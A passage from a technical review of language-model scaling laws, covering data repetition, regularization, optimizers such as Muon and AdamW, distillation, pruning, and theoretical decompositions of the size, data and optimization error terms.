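Muennighoff's team had recommended the opposite, that the number of epochs should grow slightly faster than the number of parameters as compute increases. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the loss law, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explain only 71 percent of the variance in Muennighoff's single-epoch losses, compared with 99 percent after refitting. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

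Overfitting also depends on weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P by about 70 percent, although it made single-pass training worse. With 250 million tokens and 10^19 operations, the best option under standard weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a loss of 3.14 nats. Under strong weight decay, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs reached 3.01 nats.

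Chai and Xiong found almost the same dependence on the number of extra epochs and on parameters per unique token. In their runs on a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Reports that larger models tolerate fewer repeats can therefore be correct when the amount of text is fixed but not when it grows with the model. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so models with stronger regularization should tolerate more epochs.

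They also ran a cleaner test of optimization, with the same model, text and number of repeats. Models either went through the whole text once per epoch or repeated each chunk several times in a row. Consecutive repetition raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or roughly 1.3 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. It also nearly removed the gap between loss on seen and unseen text, so a small gap again accompanied a high loss.

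### Do repeats lose value in larger models?

Qin and colleagues find that repeats are worth less when a model has more unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong find the reverse. In their experiments, training for eight epochs gave no benefit or did harm at 5 training tokens per parameter, but at 300 each repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one. Huang and colleagues agree with Chai and Xiong. In Huang's coupled fit, R* grows as the 0.45 power of unique tokens per parameter, whereas Qin's exponent is −0.42.

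The disagreement matters most for large, overtrained models. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 400 unique tokens per parameter, four epochs would be worth about 3.8 epochs of fresh text by Huang's formula, but only 1.4 by Qin's. This model is far larger than any used to fit either formula.

Chai and Xiong attribute the conflict to a difference in method: they read the value of repeats from measured single-pass curves, whereas Qin's team inferred it from a fitted law. Where loss barely falls with more text, an error of a few thousandths of a bit in the fitted curve greatly changes the inferred value. When Chai and Xiong inferred values from a fitted law in their own data, the upward trend disappeared. The additive form of Qin's law could also make repeats look less valuable, if it overestimates how much fresh text would help a small model that has already seen plenty. Qin and colleagues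 acknowledge that η absorbs any errors in their single-pass fit. The evidence therefore favors the direction Huang's team reported, but does not yet support their numbers at 8 billion parameters.

### Paraphrases

A developer can also get more training data from a text by having another model rewrite it. Qin's team used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, tables and other formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases had a higher ceiling than repeats for models below about 50 million parameters and a lower one for models above about 190 million. Their law, again extrapolated, implies that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters.

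That conclusion may depend more on the rewriting model than on paraphrasing. A model trained on other text can add knowledge that the original 100 million or billion tokens did not contain, so training on its paraphrases is not just longer training on the same sample. A small student can gain more from that knowledge than a student nearly as capable as the rewriter. Qin and colleagues used only one rewriter and did not count its compute.

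Developers can mix the two methods. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) covers mixtures of rewritten text with up to 24 passes over natural text. It applies a version of Lovelace's penalty to the natural text only, since no rewrite appears twice. Its predictions were off by 0.5 percent on average in a test at 1.7 times the largest training compute in the fit, but such a small extrapolation is weak evidence of accuracy for much larger models.

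### Diffusion models on scarce text

Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides. Each epoch masks different tokens, so the model practices different predictions on the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that this gives diffusion models the advantage when text is scarce but compute is plentiful.

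Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the autoregressive baselines in earlier comparisons had too little regularization. Those comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu's team repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, then raised the weight decay.

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
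| Weight decay 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The original gap of 0.28 nats has gone, and the two kinds of model were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The diffusion model's earlier advantage came mostly from a lack of regularization in the autoregressive baseline. The bottom row does not prove that autoregressive models are better, because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues trained the diffusion model with the weight decay they had tuned for the autoregressive one.

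Masking still helps a little. Xu's team trained autoregressive models to predict the next token from both the normal text and a randomly masked copy. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, with gains for every random seed. They estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. In these runs, the added loss from having less text also grew with model size, so size and data still interact when training repeats text.

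Diffusion models tolerate repeated text, but in single-pass training they need 2 to 5 times as much text as autoregressive models for the same compute, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their loss also eventually rises if training continues on the same text. The paper's fitted formula predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before that happens, but no run of that length has tested this prediction.

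### From small models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with under a billion parameters and at most a few billion unique tokens, while frontier models train on trillions. The finding that a few well-spaced epochs are nearly as good as fresh text is the most likely to hold at larger scales, because Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter comparison supports it directly. Models with more parameters per unique token probably overfit sooner at larger scales too, since four groups found this with different text and training recipes.

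The best number of epochs is much less certain, and depends on both the training recipe and the kind of text. In Chai and Xiong's single-source runs, the loss of a model trained on code was well above its minimum after 16 epochs, while the loss of one trained on books was still not rising. Developers who repeat only their best sources face a different problem. When half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times, the penalty for repetition was a fifth to a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million, with 20 training tokens per parameter in both cases, but it did not disappear.

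Kim's team tested part of its recipe on a larger model. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. However, much of the improvement came from a smaller batch size, and strong weight decay did not help. The best regularization for training a small model from scratch may therefore be wrong for a larger, pretrained model.

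Even if the full factor of 5.17 applied to a large model, it would lower the loss by much less. With the constants from Besiroglu's replication, that much extra effective text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.034 nats, compared with the 0.58 nats that Kim's team estimated at 200 million tokens. Chinchilla's size term, at 0.081 nats, would then be about twice its data term. Better use of the same text would help overtrained models even less, because their excess loss comes mostly from the size term.

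## Experiments that change the training procedure and keep the model size

A developer can look for better weights without new data by making extra passes over the same text, or by changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the targets that the model learns from. The architecture and the number of parameters N stay fixed. If the new procedure gives a lower loss on held-out text, the hypothesis class contains better weights than the old procedure found, and the old model's loss was above the lowest in the class by at least the improvement. These experiments give no upper bound on that gap, because someone may yet find a better procedure.

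### Learning rate, batch size and schedule

Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU hours, to find the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of N and training tokens D. Their fit, called Step Law, is

learning rate = 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^0.307 and batch size = 0.58·D^0.571 tokens

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens, so training takes about 90,000 updates. Doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by 39 percent. Doubling the number of training tokens raises the best learning rate by 24 percent and the best batch size by 49 percent.

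Li's team left that size out of the fit and trained 120 models of that size to test their formula, Step Law. The loss at Step Law's settings was 0.09 percent above the lowest they found, compared with 0.37 percent for the rule from Porian's team and 0.95 percent for the one from Kaplan's team. At a loss of about 2 nats, Kaplan's rule adds roughly 0.02 nats. With the constants from Besiroglu's replication, the data term of such a model is 0.20 nats, so replacing the worst of these rules with the best removes about a tenth of it. The loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so small errors in the settings raise it very little.

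Part of the difference comes from how the schedule ends. Developers often let the learning rate fall to one-tenth of its peak, so if the peak is high, the final rate is too high for the loss to settle. Li's team ended every run at the same low rate, which raised the best peak. If they had tuned only the peak under the usual schedule, they would have chosen one that was too low.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a loss law that splits the number of training tokens, D, into the number of updates and the batch size. The law correctly predicts how the best batch size grows. Under such a law, some of the loss usually attributed to limited data comes from a poor batch size, which a developer can correct without new text.

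### AdamW and Muon under equal tuning

Most developers have used the AdamW optimizer, which divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A newer optimizer, Muon, treats each layer's weights as one matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, writes M as PΣQᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and updates the weights in the direction PQᵀ. This sets all the singular values to one, so the weights move as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong.

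Papers have often claimed that new optimizers need only half as many tokens or half as much compute as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW baselines were badly tuned. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compares eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For models up to about 500 million parameters, the researchers tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. To measure a speed-up, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as a function of the number of training tokens and calculated how many tokens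 AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. No speed-up exceeded 1.4 times. Muon and other matrix-based optimizers did best, but their advantage shrank from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the average benchmark score was no better with Muon (66.98 percent) than with AdamW (67.15 percent).

The ranking of optimizers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was the best choice up to four times the compute-optimal amount, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times that amount. Comparisons partway through training were unreliable because the loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell.

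Xin (2026, *Tune the Baseline First*) found a similar problem in tests of weight decay. A scaled form of weight decay for Muon beat the constant form by 0.035 bits per byte (about 0.1 nats per token if a token averages four bytes) when both used the same settings. After Xin tuned both forms, the gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, or 0.007 nats per token. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token.

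### Whether the gain shrinks in larger models

Wen and Hall's team extrapolated their results to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Other evidence points to a steadier gain. According to *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), Muon reached a given loss with 1.55 times less compute, and loss fell at nearly the same rate with compute for both optimizers. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needed about half of AdamW's compute at every size tested. However, those runs used a scaling rule to carry AdamW's settings over to Muon, so the comparison could be unfair in the way Xin describes.

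The decline might come from weight decay rather than Muon itself. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that modern transformers rescale the signals between layers. The output therefore depends mostly on a weight matrix's direction and little on its norm. An update of a given length changes the direction less when the norm is larger. Weight decay keeps the norm small enough for the direction to keep changing at a useful rate. It can therefore reduce optimization error in a single pass as well as discourage memorization over many passes.

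Their method, Hyperball, controls the turning directly. It keeps every weight matrix at its starting length R, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

W_new = R·(W − ηR·u)/‖W − ηR·u‖

Here u is the optimizer's update scaled to length one and η is the learning rate. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent more token-efficient than AdamW, compared with 10 percent for Muon with ordinary weight decay. *Puro-2B* (2026) independently estimates that Hyperball reduces compute by a factor of 1.19 relative to tuned Muon, for models with 170 million to 1.7 billion parameters. These results suggest that the gain shrank at least partly because of a flaw in the recipe, though the models were far smaller than frontier models.

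Developers of large models have adopted Muon anyway. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with it, but that does not show how much Muon lowered their loss.

Training time and results after fine-tuning also matter when comparing optimizers, alongside token efficiency. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. After equal training time, however, AdamW was ahead on language models because the reference version of Muon is slow, though faster versions exist. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW gave better results after fine-tuning if pretraining used enough text, and that larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for this to happen. A lower pretraining loss may therefore not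 lead to a better model after fine-tuning.

### Speed-ups expressed as loss

An optimizer that makes each token worth s ordinary tokens lowers the loss by

(B/D^β)·(1 − s^(−β))

under the additive law. The table applies this formula with the replication's constants. The last row supposes that someone had trained Chinchilla with an optimizer twice as efficient.

| Model | Speed-up | Size term | Data term | Fall in loss |
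|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters, 21 billion tokens, best optimizer | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.041 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 193 billion tokens, Muon | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Same, Muon with Hyperball | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| Chinchilla, hypothetical optimizer | 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.017 |

These losses are rough because the constants were fitted to other text. Even so, doubling the effective number of tokens reduces the data term by 22 percent, so a speed-up that would be very valuable to a developer removes only a small part of the excess loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, changing the optimizer matters about as much as choosing a good learning rate and batch size.

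When Wen and Dang's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's. By the same formula, that corresponds to a speed-up of about 2.1 times, well above the 1.2 to 1.3 times they measured in tuned comparisons. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, so a poorly tuned baseline could explain some of the difference.

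The formula assumes that a better optimizer affects only the data term. Wen and colleagues tested whether it also lowers the loss that a model of fixed size approaches with unlimited text. They trained 130-million-parameter models on 1 billion to 128 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate each time. The fitted limit was 3.065 nats for Muon with Hyperball and 3.079 with ordinary weight decay. Hyperball fixes the length of the weight matrices, but this need not shrink the hypothesis class, because adjustable factors elsewhere in the network can compensate. The gap of 0.014 nats could therefore be optimization error that extra text does not remove, or it could be fitting error, since fitted limits are so uncertain. Even if the gap is real, it is only about 2 percent of the size term for a model this small.

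### Students that learn from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. It minimizes

−Σ p_T ln q_S

where p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and q_S is the student's. One context therefore carries information about many possible continuations. If the student ends up with a lower loss on real text than a directly trained model of the same design, its class contained better weights than direct training found.

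In experiments with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues trained one student from an ensemble and used the same method to train another from a single teacher of its own size. The ensemble's student beat direct training by 0.21 nats. The other student's loss was about 3.43 nats, 0.14 below direct training, without a larger network or any additional human text. Both students had less than one unique token per parameter, so these gaps provide little evidence about overtrained models.

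Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025) studied students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens. With a modest number of tokens, a student with a suitable teacher did better than a directly trained model. Direct training always caught up when given enough tokens or compute, even when they did not count the teacher's compute. The compute needed to catch up grew with the student's size. Distillation can thus replace some of the long training that small models now get, but longer direct training could still reach as low a loss.

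One would expect this behavior if both methods approach the best loss for a model of the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues interpret it this way, and their check with unlimited text is consistent with this. But their formulas are accurate only to about 1 percent, which is 0.02 to 0.03 nats at typical losses, so they could have missed a small lasting advantage. Both methods also use gradient-based training and might fail to find the same good weights. Whether the fitted size term equals approximation error is a separate theoretical question.

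Distillation does not separate estimation error from optimization error. Busbridge's team trained the teachers on a different part of the C4 collection from the students, so a student could learn indirectly from text it had never seen, which reduces estimation error. The teachers' richer targets may also have made training easier. The experiments show that better weights existed, but not why direct training did not find them.

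A student's failure to match its teacher is even harder to interpret. Improving the teacher lowered the student's loss on real text only up to a point, after which the loss rose. A student that does badly with a very strong teacher can therefore do better with a weaker one, so the student's architecture can represent a better solution than the one it learned from the stronger teacher. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to differences in both what the two models can represent and how well they can learn.

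Training the teacher also takes compute. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student directly with the whole budget gives a lower loss. Distillation makes more sense when the teacher already exists, or when the developer will also use it for other students or as a product.

### Networks cut from larger ones

Pruning is another way to start a small model closer to good weights. A developer takes a large trained network, the parent, removes the parts that seem least useful and trains the rest further. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how NVIDIA made models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters from one with 15 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch, and MMLU scores were up to 16 percent better. But this count leaves out the tokens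 used to train the parent, and a randomly initialized model might have done as well if it had been trained on those too.

*Small LLMs* (2026) tests this by comparing pruned models with randomly initialized ones of the same size. When the randomly initialized model gets only as many tokens as the pruned model's retraining, the pruned model performs better. When the randomly initialized model also gets as many tokens as the parent's original training used, the result depends on the type of pruning. Training from scratch can then match structured pruning, which removes whole units, such as attention heads, and leaves an ordinary smaller network. Sparse pruning, which removes individual weights throughout the network, still performs better than training from scratch.

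For ordinary dense models, then, enough direct training can make up for the head start that the parent provides. The advantage of sparse pruning is stronger evidence that training from a random start misses good weights. But the pruned network also inherits a pattern of connections that the parent's training helped to choose. A dense network with the same number of parameters has a fixed pattern of connections, so the sparse result does not show that some setting of its weights would perform equally well.

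### Latent feedback and a larger class

The modified transformer that Huang and colleagues compared with their baseline has almost the same number of parameters but does a different computation. It adds the top layer's output for one token to the input for the next:

u_t = e_t + W·rms(h_(t−1))

Here e_t is the usual input for token t, h_(t−1) is the top layer's output for the previous token, rms rescales that output to a standard size, and W is a learned matrix. When the model generates text, the previous output is already available, so each new token takes about as much compute as in an ordinary transformer. Training takes 20 to 27 percent more compute, because the model processes the text twice in most updates, first to obtain the top-layer outputs and then to use them.

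In Huang's fit, a model with latent feedback behaves like an ordinary transformer with about 1.14 times as many parameters. At equal compute, latent feedback lowered the loss of a 778-million-parameter model from 2.045 to 2.041 nats after one pass over 100 tokens per parameter. With 12.5 tokens per parameter, it raised the loss from 2.205 to 2.221 nats, because the extra compute per token meant less training on the text.

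Unlike Muon or distillation, latent feedback enlarges the hypothesis class. Setting W to zero gives an ordinary transformer, so the new class contains everything in the old one, and it may contain other distributions too. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, which limits the number of successive steps of computation. With feedback, a result from the top layer can pass through the whole stack again at the next token, so the number of successive steps can grow with the length of the text. The larger class's approximation error is no higher than the old one's and may be lower, so a lower loss with latent feedback does not show that the ordinary model's training missed better weights.

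The fitted factor of 1.14 is weaker evidence, because Huang's law allows feedback to change only the effective number of parameters and the training compute, so the fit could not have shown better use of each token. The compute savings grow with the amount of text per parameter, as expected if feedback adds capacity. With compute equal to two ordinary epochs, latent feedback needed 8 percent more compute than the ordinary model to reach the same loss at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 44 to 48 percent less at 400. The speed-ups of matrix-based optimizers also grew with the amount of text in Wen and Hall's comparison, so this pattern alone does not show whether feedback enlarges the class of functions the model can represent or improves the search within that class.

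Latent feedback is also not the best use of compute if the developer can choose the model's size. According to Huang's fit, an ordinary transformer with proportionally more parameters would use the same training compute and reach a loss 0.006 to 0.012 nats lower, but it would take more compute to run.

### Six years of better recipes and better text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the combined effect of all such improvements between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they chose a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to the much larger and more carefully filtered Ultra-FineWeb. At a compute budget of 10^19 operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced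 it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

Under the additive law with the replication's constants, a compute-optimal model at this budget has an excess loss of about 1.1 nats. Using 3.7 times as much compute would remove 0.23 nats, or 21 percent. This conversion to loss is rough because Patel and Han measured benchmark scores. The recipes also combined new architectures, which change the class, with new optimizers and schedules, which change the search. Better training procedures alone therefore probably reduced the compute needed at this scale by less than a factor of 3.7.

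The factor of 12.0 does not measure estimation error. Filtering changes the distribution of text that a model learns, so a better score after training on filtered text does not necessarily mean that the model approximates the old distribution more closely. Patel and Han also could not compare losses fairly across different training collections, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and the scores were noisy.

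Their budget was also nearly 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may help larger models less, since these have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also suggest that many architectural improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who overtrains a model would have to repeat the remaining text many times.

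## Theoretical models of the size, data and optimization errors

Several groups have studied models simple enough that they can calculate the approximation, estimation and optimization errors separately, which nobody can do for a transformer. They use these models to explain why loss follows power laws and what each error term contains.

### Two kinds of scaling

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two ways in which loss can depend on data or model size. In one, which they call variance-limited scaling, the loss of a fixed-size model approaches the value it would have with unlimited data as the number of training examples, D, grows, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D. This is because an average over D examples has a variance proportional to 1/D, and a smooth training procedure passes that variance on to the loss. When the dataset is fixed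 and the network grows, the corresponding gap shrinks as 1/width, or roughly 1/√N for N parameters. The exponent, in D or in width, is 1 for any kind of data.

In resolution-limited scaling, either data or parameters limit performance while the other is effectively unlimited, and the exponent depends on the data. Suppose the examples lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. Halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. If the model interpolates linearly between examples, its loss grows as the fourth power of that distance and so falls as D^(−4/d). A similar argument for the number of parameters, N, gives N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions. This relation between exponent and dimension held for small networks trained to imitate another network, but was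 less clear for standard image datasets. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling.

Resolution-limited and variance-limited exponents can occur in the same model. In linear models, the scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent, according to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024). If this carries over to language models, the data exponent should rise toward 1 for a small model trained on far more text than it can use. The additive law instead gives every model the same data exponent. In the Farseer fit by Li's team, smaller models do have larger data exponents, but even the smallest models' exponents are far below 1.

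### Linear regression with a power law

*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a linear regression problem in which each error has a formula. The target is a weighted sum of infinitely many independent features, plus noise with variance σ². The i-th feature has variance i^(−a), with a greater than 1, and the true weights all have the same typical size, so later features matter less. A model with N parameters takes as input only N random combinations of the features. Training makes a single pass over D examples with stochastic gradient descent, using a step size that starts at γ and is halved at regular intervals.

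The calculation is easier if the model sees the N leading features themselves, which gives the same exponents. Three errors then add to the unavoidable loss σ²:

- The features left out contribute the sum of i^(−a) over all i above N, which is about N^(1−a)/(a−1). This is the approximation error.
- Each step shrinks the error in the i-th weight by a factor of about 1 − γ·i^(−a), so after D steps a fraction of about e^(−γD·i^(−a)) remains. Training has therefore learned the features up to about k = (γD)^(1/a). If N is much larger than k, the rest contribute about k^(1−a)/(a−1).
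- Noise in the answers disturbs each learned weight and adds about σ²/D per feature, or σ²·min(N, k)/D in total.

The table gives these errors for a = 2, γ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, assuming that features up to k are fully learned and later ones are not learned at all.

| Features kept | Examples | Left out | Not yet learned | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
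| 100 | 25,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

With 25,000 examples, training reaches only the first 50 features, so raising the number of features from 100 to 1,000 doesn't lower the total. The sharp cutoff exaggerates this effect. Leaving aside noise and the shrinking step size, adding feature N lowers the loss by

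N^(−a)·(1 − e^(−2γD·N^(−a)))

For the 101st feature, this is 2 percent of the feature's variance after 1,000 examples, 39 percent after 25,000 and almost all of it after a million. An extra parameter therefore helps more when there is more data, as *Skaling* found for language models.

Lin and colleagues proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the full model's excess loss is the sum of a size term, N^(−(a−1)), and a data term, D^(−(a−1)/a). When they simulated the case a = 2 and fitted the additive law, the exponents were 1.07 and 0.49, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5. However, the proof is equally compatible with Majumdar's law, in which only the larger term counts, because the sum of two positive terms is at most twice the larger and the proof does not determine constant factors.

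The model may also explain why fitted laws have no term that grows with model size, although classical statistics predicts more noise error in larger models. A single pass barely changes the weights of features beyond k, so those weights pick up little noise. Lin and colleagues describe the noise error as strictly smaller in order than the other errors. Their formula supports this when N is far below k. In a large model with a constant initial step size, however, the noise error shrinks at the same rate as the error from unlearned features, so the fitted data term contains both.

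The amount of the data term that further training could remove depends on the noise in the answers. Bahri's team trained a similar linear model to its optimum on noiseless answers. With a = 2, their theory gives a data error that falls as 1/D, compared with 1/√D for Lin's single pass. Without noise, most of the single-pass data error is therefore optimization error when D is large. With noisy answers, a model that fits its sample exactly also fits the noise, and training to the optimum loses this advantage. Language resembles the noisy case because text has nonzero entropy.

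The exponents do not match those of language models very closely. A size exponent of 0.35 requires a = 1.35, which gives a data exponent of 0.26, while Besiroglu's replication found 0.37. Letting the importance of the features fall at a different rate from their variance can make the two exponents nearly equal, but the data exponent always stays below the size exponent. Researchers still use the framework, for example in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), but *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how such theoretical models apply to large language models.

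### Optimizer noise and distorted features

In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same model with noiseless answers and a constant step size. They find four sources of loss. Two are the model's limited capacity and the features it has not yet learned, as in Lin's analysis. The third is noise in the updates of stochastic gradient descent. The fourth is distortion, which occurs because the random combinations spread part of each important feature over many weak directions, which the model learns very slowly.

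Which sources matter depends on how fast the features' variances fall and how fast the true weights fall. This gives four phases:

- In Phase I, capacity is the main limit, and the best use of compute is to train each model almost to its limit before choosing a larger one.
- In Phase II, distortion slows training before the model reaches its limit, so it is better to stop there and use a larger model.
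- In Phase III, optimizer noise slows training first and distortion takes over later.
- In Phase IV, optimizer noise competes with capacity or with the unlearned features.

A different optimizer could change the best model size in Phases III and IV. Yet in Phase III and in parts of Phases I and IV, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, whatever the exact properties of the data. Hoffmann's team found the same growth rate for language models. A measured exponent of 0.5 is therefore not enough to determine whether capacity or the optimizer is the main limit.

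Paquette and colleagues point out that a law with only a size term and a data term gives the right compute-optimal exponents in just one part of Phase I. Their distortion term multiplies a power of N by a power of the number of steps. On its own, this term would make extra parameters less valuable as data grows, the opposite of what *Skaling* measured. But their formula holds only up to constant factors, so it does not determine the direction of the interaction. They also found that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one GPU, which they take as a warning about exponents measured in training sweeps.

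### Repeated examples in linear regression

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, extend the linear analysis to R passes over U unique examples. They first assume a fixed number of features, m, none of them negligible. If R is much smaller than the logarithm of U, each pass is worth almost as much as fresh data. If R is much larger, the excess loss levels off at

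σ²m/(2U)

where the loss is half the squared error. More passes no longer help, and only new examples can lower this remainder. So in this model, repetition removes optimization error until only estimation error is left. Because that point comes later for larger datasets, a larger dataset supports more useful passes.

In another version, each example contains a single feature, some features are much rarer than others, and the answers have no noise. With enough repetition, the model can eventually learn every feature in its sample, but not features missing from it. The maximum value of repetition grows as a power of U. In simulations, the fitted exponent was 0.279, close to the predicted 2/7.

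Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 0.2 billion to 2 billion unique tokens. They recorded how many epochs the model could train for before the run was worth less than three-quarters of the same number of fresh tokens. The number of epochs rose with the logarithm of the number of unique tokens, but stayed between about 4 and 6. The increase supports Chai and Xiong's finding that repeated text is worth more when a model has more unique text per parameter.

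The theoretical result is partly due to the constant learning rate. In the first version of the model, a single pass with a suitably decaying rate already comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss, so the value of repetition can't keep growing with the dataset. Some of the improvement from extra passes at a constant rate could therefore be had in one pass with a better schedule.

### A bound on the gap between training and test loss

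These linear models make strong assumptions about the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* instead derives a guarantee for real language models. It keeps every context in the training text and asks how high the average loss would be if the true distribution produced a new next token after each one. The guarantee applies to an altered model, with weights rounded to b bits and a small probability added to every token to prevent extreme losses. With high probability, this model's expected loss is at most the original model's training loss plus

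C·ln V + s·√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

Here V is the vocabulary size, s measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and C, the information in the rounded weights per training token, is about (N/D)·b·ln 2.

In the paper's example, a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 has a bound about 1.8 nats above its training loss of about 2 nats. The bound is meaningful, since random guessing would have a loss of about 11 nats, but it is not tight. For Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the paper used 4-bit weights and left out the largest model because rounding failed. At 4 bits, the vocabulary term and √(2C) together stay at about 2.0 nats as the models grow, and only the smaller terms, for variation between tokens and for rounding, shrink. The total is more than ten times Chinchilla's combined size and data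 terms in Besiroglu's replication.

A second version of the bound replaces the count of bits with an estimate of how much information the model absorbed during training, based on the area between its loss curve and its final loss. For the Pythia models, this information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so it grew more slowly than the amount of training text. The second bound is looser than the first at the sizes tested but falls steadily with scale. If the trend continues, the gap between training and test loss will shrink toward zero for compute-optimal models.

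Overtraining tightens the first bound because there are fewer parameters per token. At 200 tokens per parameter, the two largest terms would total about 0.3 nats if the model still tolerates rounding to 4 bits. The bound does not limit the training loss, and its guarantee applies to new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, but not to new documents.

### When the size term equals approximation error

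The fitted size term describes how far trained models, rather than the best possible weights, would remain above the floor with unlimited data. If the law is correct, it is related to approximation error by

size term = approximation error + lasting training error − (E − entropy)

where lasting training error is the loss that unlimited data would not remove. Since sweeps do not determine how far the floor E is from the entropy, the size term could be larger or smaller than the approximation error. With the correct floor, it can only be equal or larger.

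In Lin's model, the lasting training error is zero. The loss has a single minimum value, and training approaches it as D grows with N fixed, because the weights keep moving toward the best ones while the shrinking step size suppresses the noise. Bahri's linear model assumes zero lasting training error, because its analysis starts from weights at the global optimum.

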